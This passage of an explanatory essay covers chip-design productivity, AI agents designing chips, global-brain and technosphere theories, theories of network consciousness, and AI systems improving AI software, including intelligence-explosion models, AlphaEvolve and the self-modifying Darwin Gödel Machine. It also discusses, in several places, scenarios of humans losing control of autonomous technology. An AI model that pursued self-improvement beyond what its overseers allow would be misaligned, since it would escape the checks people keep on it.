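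The factor of 18 is uncertain. When Bloom and colleagues counted only the share of each company's research that seemed relevant to chips, judging by its patents, the factor fell to 8. When they counted Intel alone, it was 347, mostly because Intel was tiny in 1971, with 0.4 per cent of the industry's research spending. Every version shows a large fall in productivity.

A more basic objection concerns the word "harder". Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on the website of an American economics think tank, points out that after 25 doublings a chip is about 32 million times as dense as at the start. The next doubling adds that much density again, so it is not surprising that it takes more people than the first. The objection is fair, because over the 43 years that Bloom and colleagues studied, density rose about three-million-fold and research only 18-fold, so each researcher was adding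 far more transistors than before. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that their title might more accurately have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. But Kurzweil's law predicts exponential growth, so their measure is the right one for judging it.

It is harder to say who did the learning. The number of "researchers" is spending divided by a wage, and some of that spending went to computers and design software. The figure therefore doesn't show that 18 times as many people were at work, or that people made all the discoveries. A dollar bought far more computing in 2014 than in 1971, yet the industry still had to spend 18 times as much. The most likely explanation is that design software made each engineer much more productive, but the difficulty of finding further improvements grew even faster, as in the factory model of McNerney and colleagues.

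People also decided how hard to search for improvements. Bloom and colleagues note that chip companies often treated the next doubling as a target for their research programmes. The curve stayed steady partly because managers kept raising their budgets to keep up with it.

### Has innovation gone "under the hood"?

Smart offered an explanation for why progress might look slow even if machines are speeding it up. He was replying to Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at an American naval weapons centre, who thought innovation had been declining for more than a century.

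In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, Huebner (2005) took 7,198 events since the Middle Ages from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each year by the world's population. The resulting rate followed a lopsided bell curve that peaked in 1873. Huebner estimated from the area under the curve that the world had already reached 85 per cent of the technology it would ever find economic to develop, and would reach 95 per cent in 2038. American patents per resident had peaked in 1916.

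As Huebner says, more innovations took place in the 20th century than in the 19th, but population grew faster, so innovations per person declined. Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, argued that the people who produce innovations had become a smaller share of the world's population, which would lower the average even if they were as inventive as ever. This objection applies less to Huebner's patent figures, because they cover only one rich country.

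The list itself is a weaker foundation. Kurzweil called it arbitrary in *Entering a dark age of innovation* (Adler, 2005). It includes 37 separate entries for space shuttle missions. Huebner cites these as evidence that he may have understated the decline, but they also suggest that the list records what historians happened to notice.

The first of Smart's two main objections was about patents. Huebner's last data point was an average for the 1990s. In a passage from his review quoted in *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (stbalbach, 2005), a MetaFilter discussion, Smart says that newer data put American patents per head back at 95 per cent of their peak. But Huebner counted only patents granted to American residents, and Smart used different tables, so the figures may not be comparable.

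Smart's second objection was that innovation is passing from people to machines and so going unnoticed. He told Adler that progress increasingly happens "under the hood", in computing processes too small and abstract to list as inventions. The design, supply chain and assembly of a modern car all depend on these processes. Bailey (2005), in *Creative Accounting*, reports Smart's comparison of a Model T with a Toyota Prius, which are both cars but are very different under the bonnet. Huebner replied that it doesn't matter whether people or machines innovate, and that if historians don't notice an innovation, it is probably minor.

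Huebner's reply is too hasty, since a thousand small improvements to an engine can matter more than one famous invention. But Smart's argument is also flawed, because if the innovations are invisible, it is compatible with any count of visible ones, whether the count rises or falls.

A better test, which the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler suggested to Adler, is to measure results instead of counting inventions. Chip density works well for this because it rises whether a person, a program or a discovery in another field is responsible. Bloom and colleagues similarly note that ideas from outside the industry would raise research productivity in their figures. Hidden innovation by machines would also raise it, unless that innovation was counted in the research budget, but productivity fell. So machines may well have done a growing share of the work in one of the world's most computerised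 industries, but up to 2014 this didn't make progress accelerate.

Huebner acknowledged that the limit might lie in the human brain rather than in technology, and he listed artificial intelligence among the inventions that could reverse the decline.

### Google's layout program

In 2020 a Google team led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie announced a program meant to get better at laying out chips with practice. *Nature* published the work in 2021. The program places large blocks, such as memories, one at a time on an empty chip. It then receives a score based on estimates of how long and how crowded the wires will be, and adjusts its neural network to score higher next time. Google said the program produced layouts in under six hours that were at least as good as those that took engineers months.

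Google later named the program AlphaChip. *AI ska ge snabbare chipdesign*, an article on the Swedish electronics site etn.se, reports that Google used it to lay out three generations of its own AI chips, and that the program's creators say it becomes better and faster with each new design. That would be learning in the stronger sense, because the network itself, rather than an engineer, would retain what it learned from practice on old chips and use it on new ones.

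Other specialists doubted the results. In 2023 Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce them and found that older methods often did as well or better. These included simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes and gradually accepts fewer of those that make the design worse. Google replied that Kahng's group had given the program too little computing power and had not first trained it on other chips. *Nature* attached a warning to the paper in 2023, then removed the warning in 2024 and published an addendum.

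The 2023 test left out the practice, so it couldn't show whether experience with earlier chips helps. Google's use of the program for real chips is good evidence that it works, but not that it beats the alternatives. Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded a company, Ricursive Intelligence, to train a similar system on many kinds of chip.

### Chip design in 2026

AI agents can now do most of the steps in designing a simple chip. In March 2026, Krishna and colleagues at the company Verkor gave their agent a 219-word description of a small processor. Twelve hours later, it had produced a finished layout with performance roughly equal to a cheap laptop chip from 2011. The agent built several complete versions, compared them and kept the fastest. However, the layout used a model manufacturing process for research and teaching, so no factory could have made the chip without changes to the layout.

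The agent's choices depended heavily on the brief. It sometimes produced a much worse processor when the brief didn't include a line limiting the average number of clock cycles per instruction. It also made some odd mistakes, such as assuming that fewer lines of code would mean a shorter signal path. The older design tools corrected this error by reporting the actual timing.

By May, newer AI models had removed some of these limits. In *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), the agent started from a rough idea and a research paper, wrote its own specification, and in 80 hours designed a much larger circuit for running language models. Kelly predicted this kind of trend, with people having less to specify. But Verkor's engineers found that their review of the agent's work had become the main bottleneck, and that the agent sometimes set itself unrealistic targets.

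AI has also improved chips that companies make. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that changes proposed by its models had shrunk two main units of Jalapeño, its first chip for running AI models, by about 13 and 10 per cent, and that the changes worked in the finished silicon. Its models also improved parts of AMD's next flagship graphics chip by up to 14 per cent on a combined measure of power, performance and area, and AMD has sent some of the changes for manufacturing. With Jalapeño, an AI model has helped to design a chip that can run its successors.

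Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* reports that the newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, did best in OpenAI's tests on two small open-source processors. The models did better when they redesigned a processor from its specification than when they improved the existing code.

It is less clear how much faster all this makes the whole process. *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* (Shilov, 2026) reports a development time of nine months, half of Verkor's lower estimate for a leading-edge chip, but the companies gave few details. *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) collects claims from companies that sell design software, and these claims vary widely. Synopsys says its agents produce checked code up to 50 times as fast as its older process, while its customer Fujitsu reports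 a gain of 10 to 30 per cent in writing code. These figures measure different tasks, and nearly all come from the sellers or their customers.

Layout is harder to speed up because a single run of the software can take days or weeks. AI models have also been worse at it. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026) tested 11 leading models from that spring on 353 layout tasks and found that they were much better at understanding the ideas than at using the tools.

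People still have work to do at every stage between the idea and the finished chip:

| Stage | What software and AI agents can do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a product | Compare possible designs | Decide what to build and pay for it |
| Writing the circuit description | Write nearly all of it | Set goals and review the result |
| Checking for bugs | Write and run the tests | Decide when the testing is good enough |
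| Layout | Place the parts and wires | Settle trade-offs between speed, power and size |
| Approval | Run the final checks | Commit the money for manufacturing |
| Manufacturing | Control machines and move silicon wafers | Build, supply and repair the factory, and trace faults |
| Testing the first chips | Run tests and analyse the results | Set up the hardware and decide whether to sell it |

People keep some design decisions by choice. Synopsys plans to release the seven design agents described in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) by the end of the year, but a manager at the company told Tom's Hardware that people would keep the crucial approvals. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents wrote, improved and tested a processor, but a person set the goals, approved the work and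 decided when to stop. A company could hand over more of these decisions if it were willing to accept the risk. A bug in the circuit may mean buying a new set of masks, the stencils that a factory uses to print a chip's patterns, and one set can cost more than $30 million, according to Krishna and colleagues.

The factory work is harder to hand over. If everyone left, an agent with electricity and a task could finish a design in a few hours or days, but that design would only be a computer file. Turning the file into a chip takes purified silicon, dozens of chemicals and some of the most complicated machines ever built, all of which people would have to keep supplying.

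## The internet and the planet's machinery as a single thinking system

A chip factory depends on mines, power stations, ships and banks, and on the people who run them. A single machine may therefore be too small a unit in which to look for intelligence. Several writers have suggested that the whole network, including its human users, could become intelligent.

In an essay for a 1993 symposium sponsored by NASA, Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, predicted that technology would create intelligence greater than ours within thirty years. He described four ways this could happen:

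1. Computers could become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. Large computer networks and their users could together "wake up" as superhumanly intelligent entities.
3. The connection between people and computers could become so close that the users themselves would count as superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biologists could find ways to improve the human mind.

By "wake up" he mainly meant becoming superhumanly intelligent, not conscious. He also gave firmer dates than most forecasters do, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

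Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence would probably be much easier than building a mind from nothing, because the human brain had already solved the hardest problems. He suggested letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments, and designing software that made a group more effective than its members. He thought the internet was advancing fastest of the projects on his list, and that people vastly underestimated it.

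Vinge was right about the internet but apparently wrong about which route was easier. Companies mostly took the first route, training AI models on huge collections of chips, and the best models now outdo human experts at a growing range of intellectual work. Chess followed a similar course. From 1998, people and computers played as teams, and for some years these teams could beat programs playing alone, but today's programs gain little or nothing from a human partner. The period Vinge predicted has another four years to run, and his dates look much more accurate than his judgment about the easier route.

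The network and its users still mattered, because AI models learned largely from text that people had put on the internet. But the users only supplied material for training, which took place in particular companies' data centres. Supplying it did not make the rest of the network any more aware.

Vinge anticipated how easily people might confuse an intelligent program with an intelligent network. He imagined researchers adjusting only some parameters of a model and being surprised by the result. If networked devices were common enough by then, he wrote, it might seem as if "our artifacts as a whole had suddenly awakened". One program with access to millions of devices could give that impression even if the devices had learned nothing.

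### A web whose links strengthen with use

Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, has developed the idea of an intelligent network in more detail. He calls the network of people and their information technology a "global brain", a term the writer Peter Russell coined in 1982. He compares web pages to neurons and the links between them to synapses.

An ordinary web link differs from a synapse in that it stays the same however many people use it. In 1996 Heylighen and his colleague Johan Bollen proposed three rules to change this:

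1. When a reader goes from page A to page B, strengthen the link from A to B.
2. When a reader goes from A to B and then to C, also strengthen a direct link from A to C.
3. When a reader goes from A to B, add some strength to the link back from B to A.

Each page then shows its strongest links first. If readers often go from a page about knots to one about sailing and then to one about rope, the second rule creates a shortcut from knots to rope that no author wrote. Bollen and Heylighen tried the rules on a network of 150 common English nouns whose links started out random, and the visitors' choices gradually connected words with related meanings.

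This is a real learning process, and software can use the stored knowledge directly. But readers do all the exploring, so the links stop improving when people stop clicking. The rules also strengthen whatever is frequent, whether or not it is good, like the Hebbian learning that Watson's group describes. For example, a page at the top of a list gets more clicks because of its position, which helps keep it there.

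Showing people the most popular links first weakens a standard defence of the global brain, because they no longer choose independently. Critics fear that the global brain would make people more alike, and supporters reply that a group judges well only if its members think independently.

Heylighen also expects the network to take over coordination from traditional organisations. Navigation apps already do a little of this. Thousands of phones transmit their owners' speeds, and the software uses this data to route later drivers around traffic jams without direction from a police officer or city planner. Supporters of the global brain conclude that nobody could command such a system.

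Somebody can still be in charge of the software when it takes over coordination from officials. Nobody plans each driver's route, but a company owns the app and can change how it chooses routes. Governments can also interfere with the network the app depends on. In January 2011, the Egyptian government ordered internet providers to shut down, which cut off most of the country for about five days.

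### What experts expected by 2020

Between November 2005 and April 2006, the Pew Internet & American Life Project, a research organisation, asked internet specialists whether autonomous technology would be a serious problem by 2020. In its scenario, automated systems would replace people in some key activities, such as surveillance and security. Technology beyond human control would then create dangers that nobody recognised until it was too late to reverse them.

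Anderson and Rainie (2006) reported in *The Future of the Internet II* that 42 per cent of the 742 respondents agreed, 54 per cent disagreed and 4 per cent did not answer. Rainie told InternetNews' *Internet Visionaries* that it was "a very split verdict". The respondents had volunteered or been recruited through colleagues, so the figures cannot be generalised to all internet experts.

In the comments in Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet II*, many engineers and computer scientists objected to the phrase "impossible to reverse". Fred Baker, who chaired the Internet Society's board, wrote that no computer would be completely out of control until it could stop people from pulling its plug. But the writer Howard Rheingold thought complexity was already a problem, since power grids had become too complicated to control predictably at all times. Leigh Estabrook, a professor at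 the University of Illinois, thought that people always have control but often give it up. Her example was an airline agent who says "the computer won't allow it", although people programmed the computer that way.

The full scenario did not come true by 2020. Governments and companies had automated a great deal of surveillance, but people still ran the systems and could shut them down. But removing people did cause serious harm in some places. In 2016 the Australian government largely automated the recovery of welfare overpayments. The scheme, known as Robodebt, sent hundreds of thousands of wrong demands for money. The government abandoned it and promised refunds only after years of complaints and a legal challenge.

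Estabrook's comment has held up best, because officials had chosen to remove the checks and could restore them. Baker's idea of pulling the plug is less reassuring than it sounds, since a hospital that can't treat patients without its computers is unlikely to want to shut them off. By 2018, experts surveyed by Pew were worried that people would give up independence, privacy and choice for the apparent advantages of AI (VentureBeat, 2018).

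The scenario's design also made it hard to check later. It described dangers that nobody would recognise in time, so a lack of visible danger in 2020 is only weak evidence against it. It also combined whether people would lose control with when, so someone who expected this to happen in 2040 had to disagree, as did someone who thought it would never happen.

### What would show that a network is conscious?

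Most of Pew's respondents were discussing control, which people can test by trying to switch something off, but there is no similar test for consciousness. The internet has no nervous system like ours, and if a program on it wrote that it felt lonely, this would be weak evidence of consciousness, because programs can copy the many sentences people have written about loneliness. Judging whether the internet is conscious therefore requires a theory of consciousness, and the leading theories differ on what to look for.

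The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory is based on physical cause and effect. Its measure, Φ (phi), is how much a system's present state determines its own past and future states beyond what the parts would do separately. To find Φ, a researcher has to compare different ways of cutting the system into parts and identify the cut that makes the least difference. If some cut makes no difference, Φ is zero and, according to the theory, the system is not conscious as a whole.

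Even if each cut makes only two parts, a system with n elements has 2^(n−1) − 1 possible cuts. That is 7 for four elements and about 10^90 for 300, so nobody can calculate Φ for the internet this way. The calculation may be unnecessary, though, because under the theory, when conscious systems would overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. A person's brain is probably far more integrated than the connections between people, so a network that includes its users would not be conscious, however intelligently it behaved.

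In functionalist theories, consciousness depends on what a system's parts do, not on what they are made of. In global workspace theory, for example, the brain has many specialised processes that compete for a shared workspace with limited capacity. Information becomes conscious when it enters the workspace and the brain broadcasts it to the other processes, which can then use it for speech, memory or planning. The internet copies messages widely but has no workspace shared by all its programs, though engineers could in principle build one.

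The theories may therefore agree that today's internet isn't conscious and still disagree about what would change that:

| System | Integrated information theory | Functionalist theories |
|---|---|---|
| Today's internet | Probably not conscious, because its parts are too loosely integrated | Probably not conscious, because it lacks the right organisation |
| An exact simulation of a human brain, running on ordinary computers across the internet | Not conscious, because the chips have little integration | Conscious, because it does everything the brain does |
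| A huge grid of simple logic gates with the right feedback but no useful function | Conscious, possibly more so than a person | Not conscious |

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised cases like the grid in 2014 as an objection to integrated information theory, and Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. Functionalists face awkward cases too, because a large enough group of people could carry out the same steps as a brain.

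The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel used this kind of case in a 2015 paper called "If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious". Materialism is the view that everything, including the mind, is physical. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. If materialism is true, people and rabbits are conscious because of how their matter is organised.
2. Aliens with very different bodies could be conscious too. One of his imaginary species has a brain distributed among detachable limbs that communicate by light. Another has millions of insects in its head instead of neurons.
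3. So a conscious being can have gaps between its parts, and the parts can be animals.
4. The United States is a physical thing whose parts exchange huge amounts of information. It takes in resources, responds to threats and keeps records of its own condition.
5. Materialists therefore have no good reason to accept the aliens and reject the United States.

Schwitzgebel's argument mainly shows that we can't rule out a conscious country, or a conscious internet, just because the idea is strange. He doesn't insist that the United States is conscious. A reader could avoid that conclusion by giving up materialism or finding a relevant difference.

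Tononi's rule against overlapping conscious systems offers a way to avoid this conclusion, but it also implies that if communication between people ever became more integrated than their individual brains, each person would stop being conscious, perhaps without any visible change in behaviour. A simpler reply is that we accept the aliens as conscious because each can hold a conversation and pursue its own plans. The United States does these things only through officials who are already conscious, and the internet has no official spokesman.

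### Peter Haff's technosphere

Peter Haff, a geologist and engineer at Duke University, describes a global system without claiming that it is conscious. In *Technosphere*, Haff (2023) defines this system as the interlinked network of the world's people and their technology, including farm soils, phones, armies, courts and governments. He counts it as one of the Earth's spheres, alongside the atmosphere and the biosphere. He calls it autonomous because it is largely beyond human control, which is close to Winner's view.

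Haff (2014), in *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene*, sets out six rules for the relationship between people and this system:

1. *Inaccessibility*: the large parts of the technosphere cannot directly influence the behaviour of the people in it.
2. *Impotence*: most people cannot significantly influence large technological systems.
3. *Control*: a person cannot control a technological system that has more possible behaviours than the person has.
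4. *Reciprocity*: a person can interact directly only with systems of about the same size.
5. *Performance*: most people must do at least some work that keeps the technosphere running.
6. *Provision*: the technosphere must give most people conditions in which they can survive and function.

Technosphere Magazine's *Taking on the Technosphere* observes that people work for infrastructure as much as it works for them, and that when part of a power grid fails, people and machines rush to restore it. A householder deals only with a socket, a meter and a bill, never with the national grid as a whole. She can't redesign the grid, but her payments support it, and in return it powers her fridge.

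The third rule is the strongest support for the idea that people can't steer the system from inside. It comes from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby, who argued that a controller needs enough different responses to deal with the disturbances it faces. But it only has to deal with those that affect the result it is meant to control. A thermostat can only turn a heater on and off, yet it keeps a room warm even though the air can move in countless ways. Haff's rule is also about a single person, and a government or a group of countries has many more responses. Haff gives good reason to doubt that anyone could control everything, but people can still control particular outcomes.

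Donges, Lucht and colleagues think Haff leaves too little room for human agency, and propose models in which society and technology change each other (*The Technosphere in Earth system analysis*, 2017). Other critics doubt that the technosphere is a single system. technosphere.blog's *Does the technosphere exist?* (2025) compares it to the cryosphere, the Earth's frozen water. Glaciers in Norway and Chile belong to the same category, but they don't form one connected whole the way living things do.

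Haff goes beyond loss of control and says the technosphere has a purpose, which is to survive. He says this doesn't imply consciousness or intention, and that every physical system has the same purpose. If so, even a candle flame has it, and the purpose isn't evidence that technology is becoming self-directed. He also doesn't think the technosphere could do without people. He argues that it needs ever more energy to maintain and improve human life, but that if the side effects multiply too quickly for people to adapt, they will no longer be able to do their part and the system will collapse.

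### A trillion tonnes of mostly buildings and roads

Estimates of the technosphere's mass depend heavily on what researchers include. In 2017, the geologist Jan Zalasiewicz and colleagues estimated it at about 30 trillion tonnes, most of it soil and sediment that people had disturbed. *Delineating the technosphere* (Galbraith, Al Faisal and colleagues, 2025) counts only manufactured things still in use, leaving out soil, waste, people and institutions, and reaches a total of about one trillion tonnes. Roughly half of that is buildings and a third is transport infrastructure, while everything movable, from ships to clothes, makes up less than 2 per cent.

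Computing and communications equipment, with the structures that house it, weighs about 17 billion tonnes, also less than 2 per cent of the technosphere's mass. This figure could be wrong by a factor of five, and weight is a poor guide to intelligence. But most of the technosphere is concrete, brick, gravel and asphalt, and nobody would expect those materials to be intelligent.

The growth figures are more relevant. Since 1900 the mass has increased by about 3.6 per cent a year and doubled about every 20 years, much faster than the human population. Galbraith and colleagues describe this with a simple equation:

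dT/dt = cT

T is the total mass and c is its growth rate. If c stays constant, the technosphere grows exponentially, because diggers, factories and roads help people build more of them. A termite mound protects the termites, but it doesn't directly help them build another mound.

This seems to support Kelly's view that technology creates the conditions for more technology, although c has not stayed constant through history. If the mass had always grown at 3 per cent a year, there would have been only one tonne of technology in about 1330, but the much older Great Pyramid alone weighs about 6 million tonnes. Galbraith and colleagues estimate that the average growth rate before 1900 was below 0.1 per cent. Fossil fuels and changes in society probably account for much of the increase, and other changes could bring c down to zero. Galbraith and colleagues write that growth that feeds on itself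 "does not imply autonomy", because people still have to build and maintain everything.

### Could a planet be intelligent?

Frank, Grinspoon and Walker (2022), in *Intelligence as a planetary scale process*, go beyond Haff by asking whether a planet can have intelligence. They define planetary intelligence as collective knowledge that operates across a planet and is part of how its systems work. They describe the paper as a thought experiment, according to the University of Rochester, where Frank teaches.

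They suggest five properties to look for. The planet's behaviour should emerge from its parts without being reducible to them, information should flow through its networks, and that information should mean something to the system. The planet should also adapt as a whole and maintain the conditions it needs to continue.

Oxygen illustrates what Frank and colleagues mean by information with meaning. On a lifeless planet, chemistry can raise or lower oxygen levels, but nothing uses the change as a signal. On Earth, living things respond to oxygen in ways that affect its level. Bacteria filled the air with oxygen about 2.5 billion years ago, which led to an ozone layer that both protects life and depends on it. Frank and colleagues compare this layer to a cell's membrane, although they call such examples highly speculative.

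They think the Earth now has an "immature" technosphere, which scores lower on planetary intelligence than the biosphere did before it. Industry spans the planet and passes information around it, but damages the climate on which it depends. To describe the problem, they use a ratio from an earlier climate model:

γ = (S × P × N) / (B × ΔT)

S is how strongly carbon dioxide warms the planet, P is emissions per person, and N is the largest population the planet can support. B is the natural birth rate, and ΔT is the temperature change the civilisation can tolerate. If γ is above 1, the civilisation changes the climate faster than natural processes can respond. Doubling emissions per person doubles γ, and so does halving the tolerable temperature change. In one run of the model for an Earth-like planet, the population fell by half within three centuries.

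This ratio measures whether a civilisation can last, not whether it is intelligent. A planet might keep its temperature steady for a billion years without solving any new problems. The proposal also doesn't support the idea that technology will become intelligent by itself as it grows, because growth raises γ.

Frank and colleagues' best example of progress is the international effort to stop chemicals called CFCs from destroying the ozone layer. They call it only "nascent" planetary intelligence, because individuals and governments made the decisions. A mature technosphere would deliberately regulate its effects on the planet, though not necessarily through a central authority. Even rule by a benevolent dictator would not qualify, because control would be in one place. They don't explain in detail how billions of people would reach such decisions together.

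### Who owns it, and who decides?

Some critics object that talk of a planetary system or mind hides the people who own the machines. In *Artifacts have consequences, not agency* (2017), the human ecologist Alf Hornborg argues that we can't expose unequal power between people unless we distinguish people from things. He is criticizing other theorists who blur that distinction, not Haff, but his argument applies to Haff too.

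Hornborg describes the textile factories of nineteenth-century Britain as a way for their owners to obtain the labour and land of people elsewhere in the world, though an engineer might describe them as machines that put coal and steam to work. Pasquinelli, in *The Automaton of the Anthropocene*, similarly compares the technosphere to the factory in Marx's writing, where a system of machines runs without stopping and organises everyone's work. The owners of such a factory controlled the machines and set the hours, even if a worker might well feel that the machines were in charge.

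Haff's second rule leaves room for this objection. He says that *most* people can't significantly influence large technological systems, which implies that a few can. Within weeks of buying Twitter in 2022, Elon Musk changed the rules of a network with more than 200 million daily users, though the other users had no more control over it than before.

The idea of a planetary mind can also be useful to people in power. The geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky developed the concept of the "noosphere", or sphere of mind, in the first half of the twentieth century. Environmental History Now's *Rethinking Incomplete Metaphors for the Earth System* (2026) reports that people in Russia have since used the concept to promote policies for monitoring information, which was far from Vernadsky's aim.

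Haff's partial answer is that a detached, physical view shows which human goals are achievable. Some patterns do persist under very different owners, such as the rapid growth of energy use in both the capitalist United States and the communist Soviet Union. But the website Gaian Systems accuses him of championing the technosphere's interests and argues that a "humane technosphere" is possible. Even if nobody can easily stop the world's energy use from growing, particular people still decide whether to build a coal plant or a solar farm, and who gets the electricity.

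## AI systems that do AI research

AI systems that do AI research come closest to technology literally learning to improve itself. In Arthur and Polak's simulation, the circuits got better while the search that produced them stayed the same. When an AI model finds a better way to train AI models, the search can improve too, because the next model may be better at finding further improvements.

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker, described this possibility in 1965. His argument has three steps:

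1. Suppose someone builds an "ultraintelligent machine", which far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can.
3. Its successors could do the same, so there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people would need to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

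The second step follows from the definition, but the third is less certain, because each machine could improve on the last by a smaller amount. If the first redesign adds 10 points to some score and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never reaches 20 points. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection to Good's argument in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They think the explosion may not happen if ideas get harder to find, as they did in chip-making, or if research runs short of something else it needs.

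### When progress speeds itself up

A simple model makes the objection precise. Let S be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given set of chips, and let R be the total amount of research to date:

S = R^r

The exponent r measures how much research improves software efficiency. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed set of chips, doubling the software's efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. But each doubling also takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

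| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 4 months |
| 1 | The same | 1 year |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 14 and a half years |

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. At r = 1.2, all the doublings take about nine years in total, so the model predicts infinite efficiency by then. Real software can't become infinitely efficient, because any task takes some minimum amount of computing. So r would have to fall below 1 at some point, perhaps after a great deal of progress.

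Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, looked at how much past research effort had improved AI algorithms, and concluded that the feedback from AI improving its own software could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden use a central estimate of 1.2 doublings of software efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If AI did the research, each doubling of efficiency would take nearly three times as long as the last at 0.4, and only 0.6 times as long at 3.6.

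Cunningham and colleagues estimate that r is 1, because the efficiency of AI software and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. But they also cite a newer estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would put r at about 2.1. The evidence is too rough to show whether r is above or below 1.

A problem with all these estimates is that AI companies' research staff and computing power have grown together, so it's hard to tell how much of the past improvement came from each. If most of it came from computing power, adding AI researchers without adding chips would achieve less than r suggests. The simple model also assumes that AI has replaced every human researcher, which hasn't happened.

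Cunningham and colleagues allow for partial automation by multiplying r by two more numbers. The first is how much research effort rises when AI gets more capable, and the second is how much more capable AI gets when software becomes more efficient. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, and estimate the second number at 6.5. If r is 1, acceleration can sustain itself only if each extra point on the index makes research at least 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, two successive models from the AI company Anthropic, are one point apart.

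Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity while the index rose by about 16 points, which is 9 per cent a point. At that rate, the product is only about 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, but they expect the gain per point to keep rising.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar threshold, modelled on the reproduction number of an epidemic. In its model, a company can speed up research without crossing the threshold, for example by making its researchers more productive in ways unrelated to AI. A company can also cross the threshold before anyone sees research speed up. Fast progress in AI is therefore weak evidence on whether Good was right.

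### AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Two programs from May 2025 were early examples of AI improving AI software. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve starts with a working program, written by engineers who also mark the parts it may change and supply a way to score the results. It then repeats this routine:

1. Pick some of the best programs so far and show them to a language model.
2. Have the model suggest changes to the code.
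3. Run each new version and score it.
4. Store the good ones for later rounds.

The routine resembles Arthur and Polak's, except that a language model trained on a huge amount of human code makes the changes instead of a random process. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, while the best general method since 1969 had needed 49. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known answer for about three-quarters and beat it for about a fifth.

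AlphaEvolve also sped up an important part of the code for training Google's Gemini models by 23 per cent, which cut their total training time by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve's suggestions came from Gemini models, so this was a case of AI helping to make its successor. But the effect was small. At 1 per cent a round, it would take about 70 rounds to double the speed of training, and Google DeepMind reckoned that each round took months.

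The Darwin Gödel Machine, by Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues, changes its own code. Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical "Gödel machine", which would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

One self-improving AI system begins as a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the software that lets it read and edit files. The agent studies its failures, then proposes and makes a change to its own software. The new version attempts a set of programming tasks. Any version that still works goes into an archive, and later rounds can start from mediocre versions as well as the best. After 80 rounds, the agent could fix 50 per cent of the real software bugs in a standard test, up from 20 per cent. Its changes included better editing tools and a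 way to write several solutions and choose among them.

The changes also helped when the researchers put a different language model into the agent, so they were more general than tricks for one model. Progress was slower when the researchers had one fixed version of the agent make all the changes, which is good evidence that the process got better at finding improvements. However, the agent rewrote only the tools around the language model, not the model itself, and people chose the test.

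By 2026, AI models had become much better at this kind of work. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the code's average speed after these changes rose from about three times the original in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

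### Ten thousand agents and one proof

In September 2026, OpenAI tried a much larger search on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases flow. A million-dollar prize had been on offer since 2000 for settling whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", reaching infinite speed. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that a flow can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on it. That is at most 880,000 hours of combined work, or about a century. A proof checker, a program that verifies each logical step, confirmed the result.

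Machines did the searching here and most of the selecting, since the proof checker could reject a bad argument without a mathematician's help. But people had chosen the problem and defined what would count as an answer, and they may also have contributed to the method. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Terence Tao reported that in November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof, written with a lot of help from AI, that a flow can blow up without any outside force.

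Mathematics suits this kind of search because checking a proof is quick and reliable. An idea for training AI models is harder to judge because it may work on a small model but fail on a large one, and finding out can take weeks and thousands of chips.

### How much faster was AI research in late 2026?

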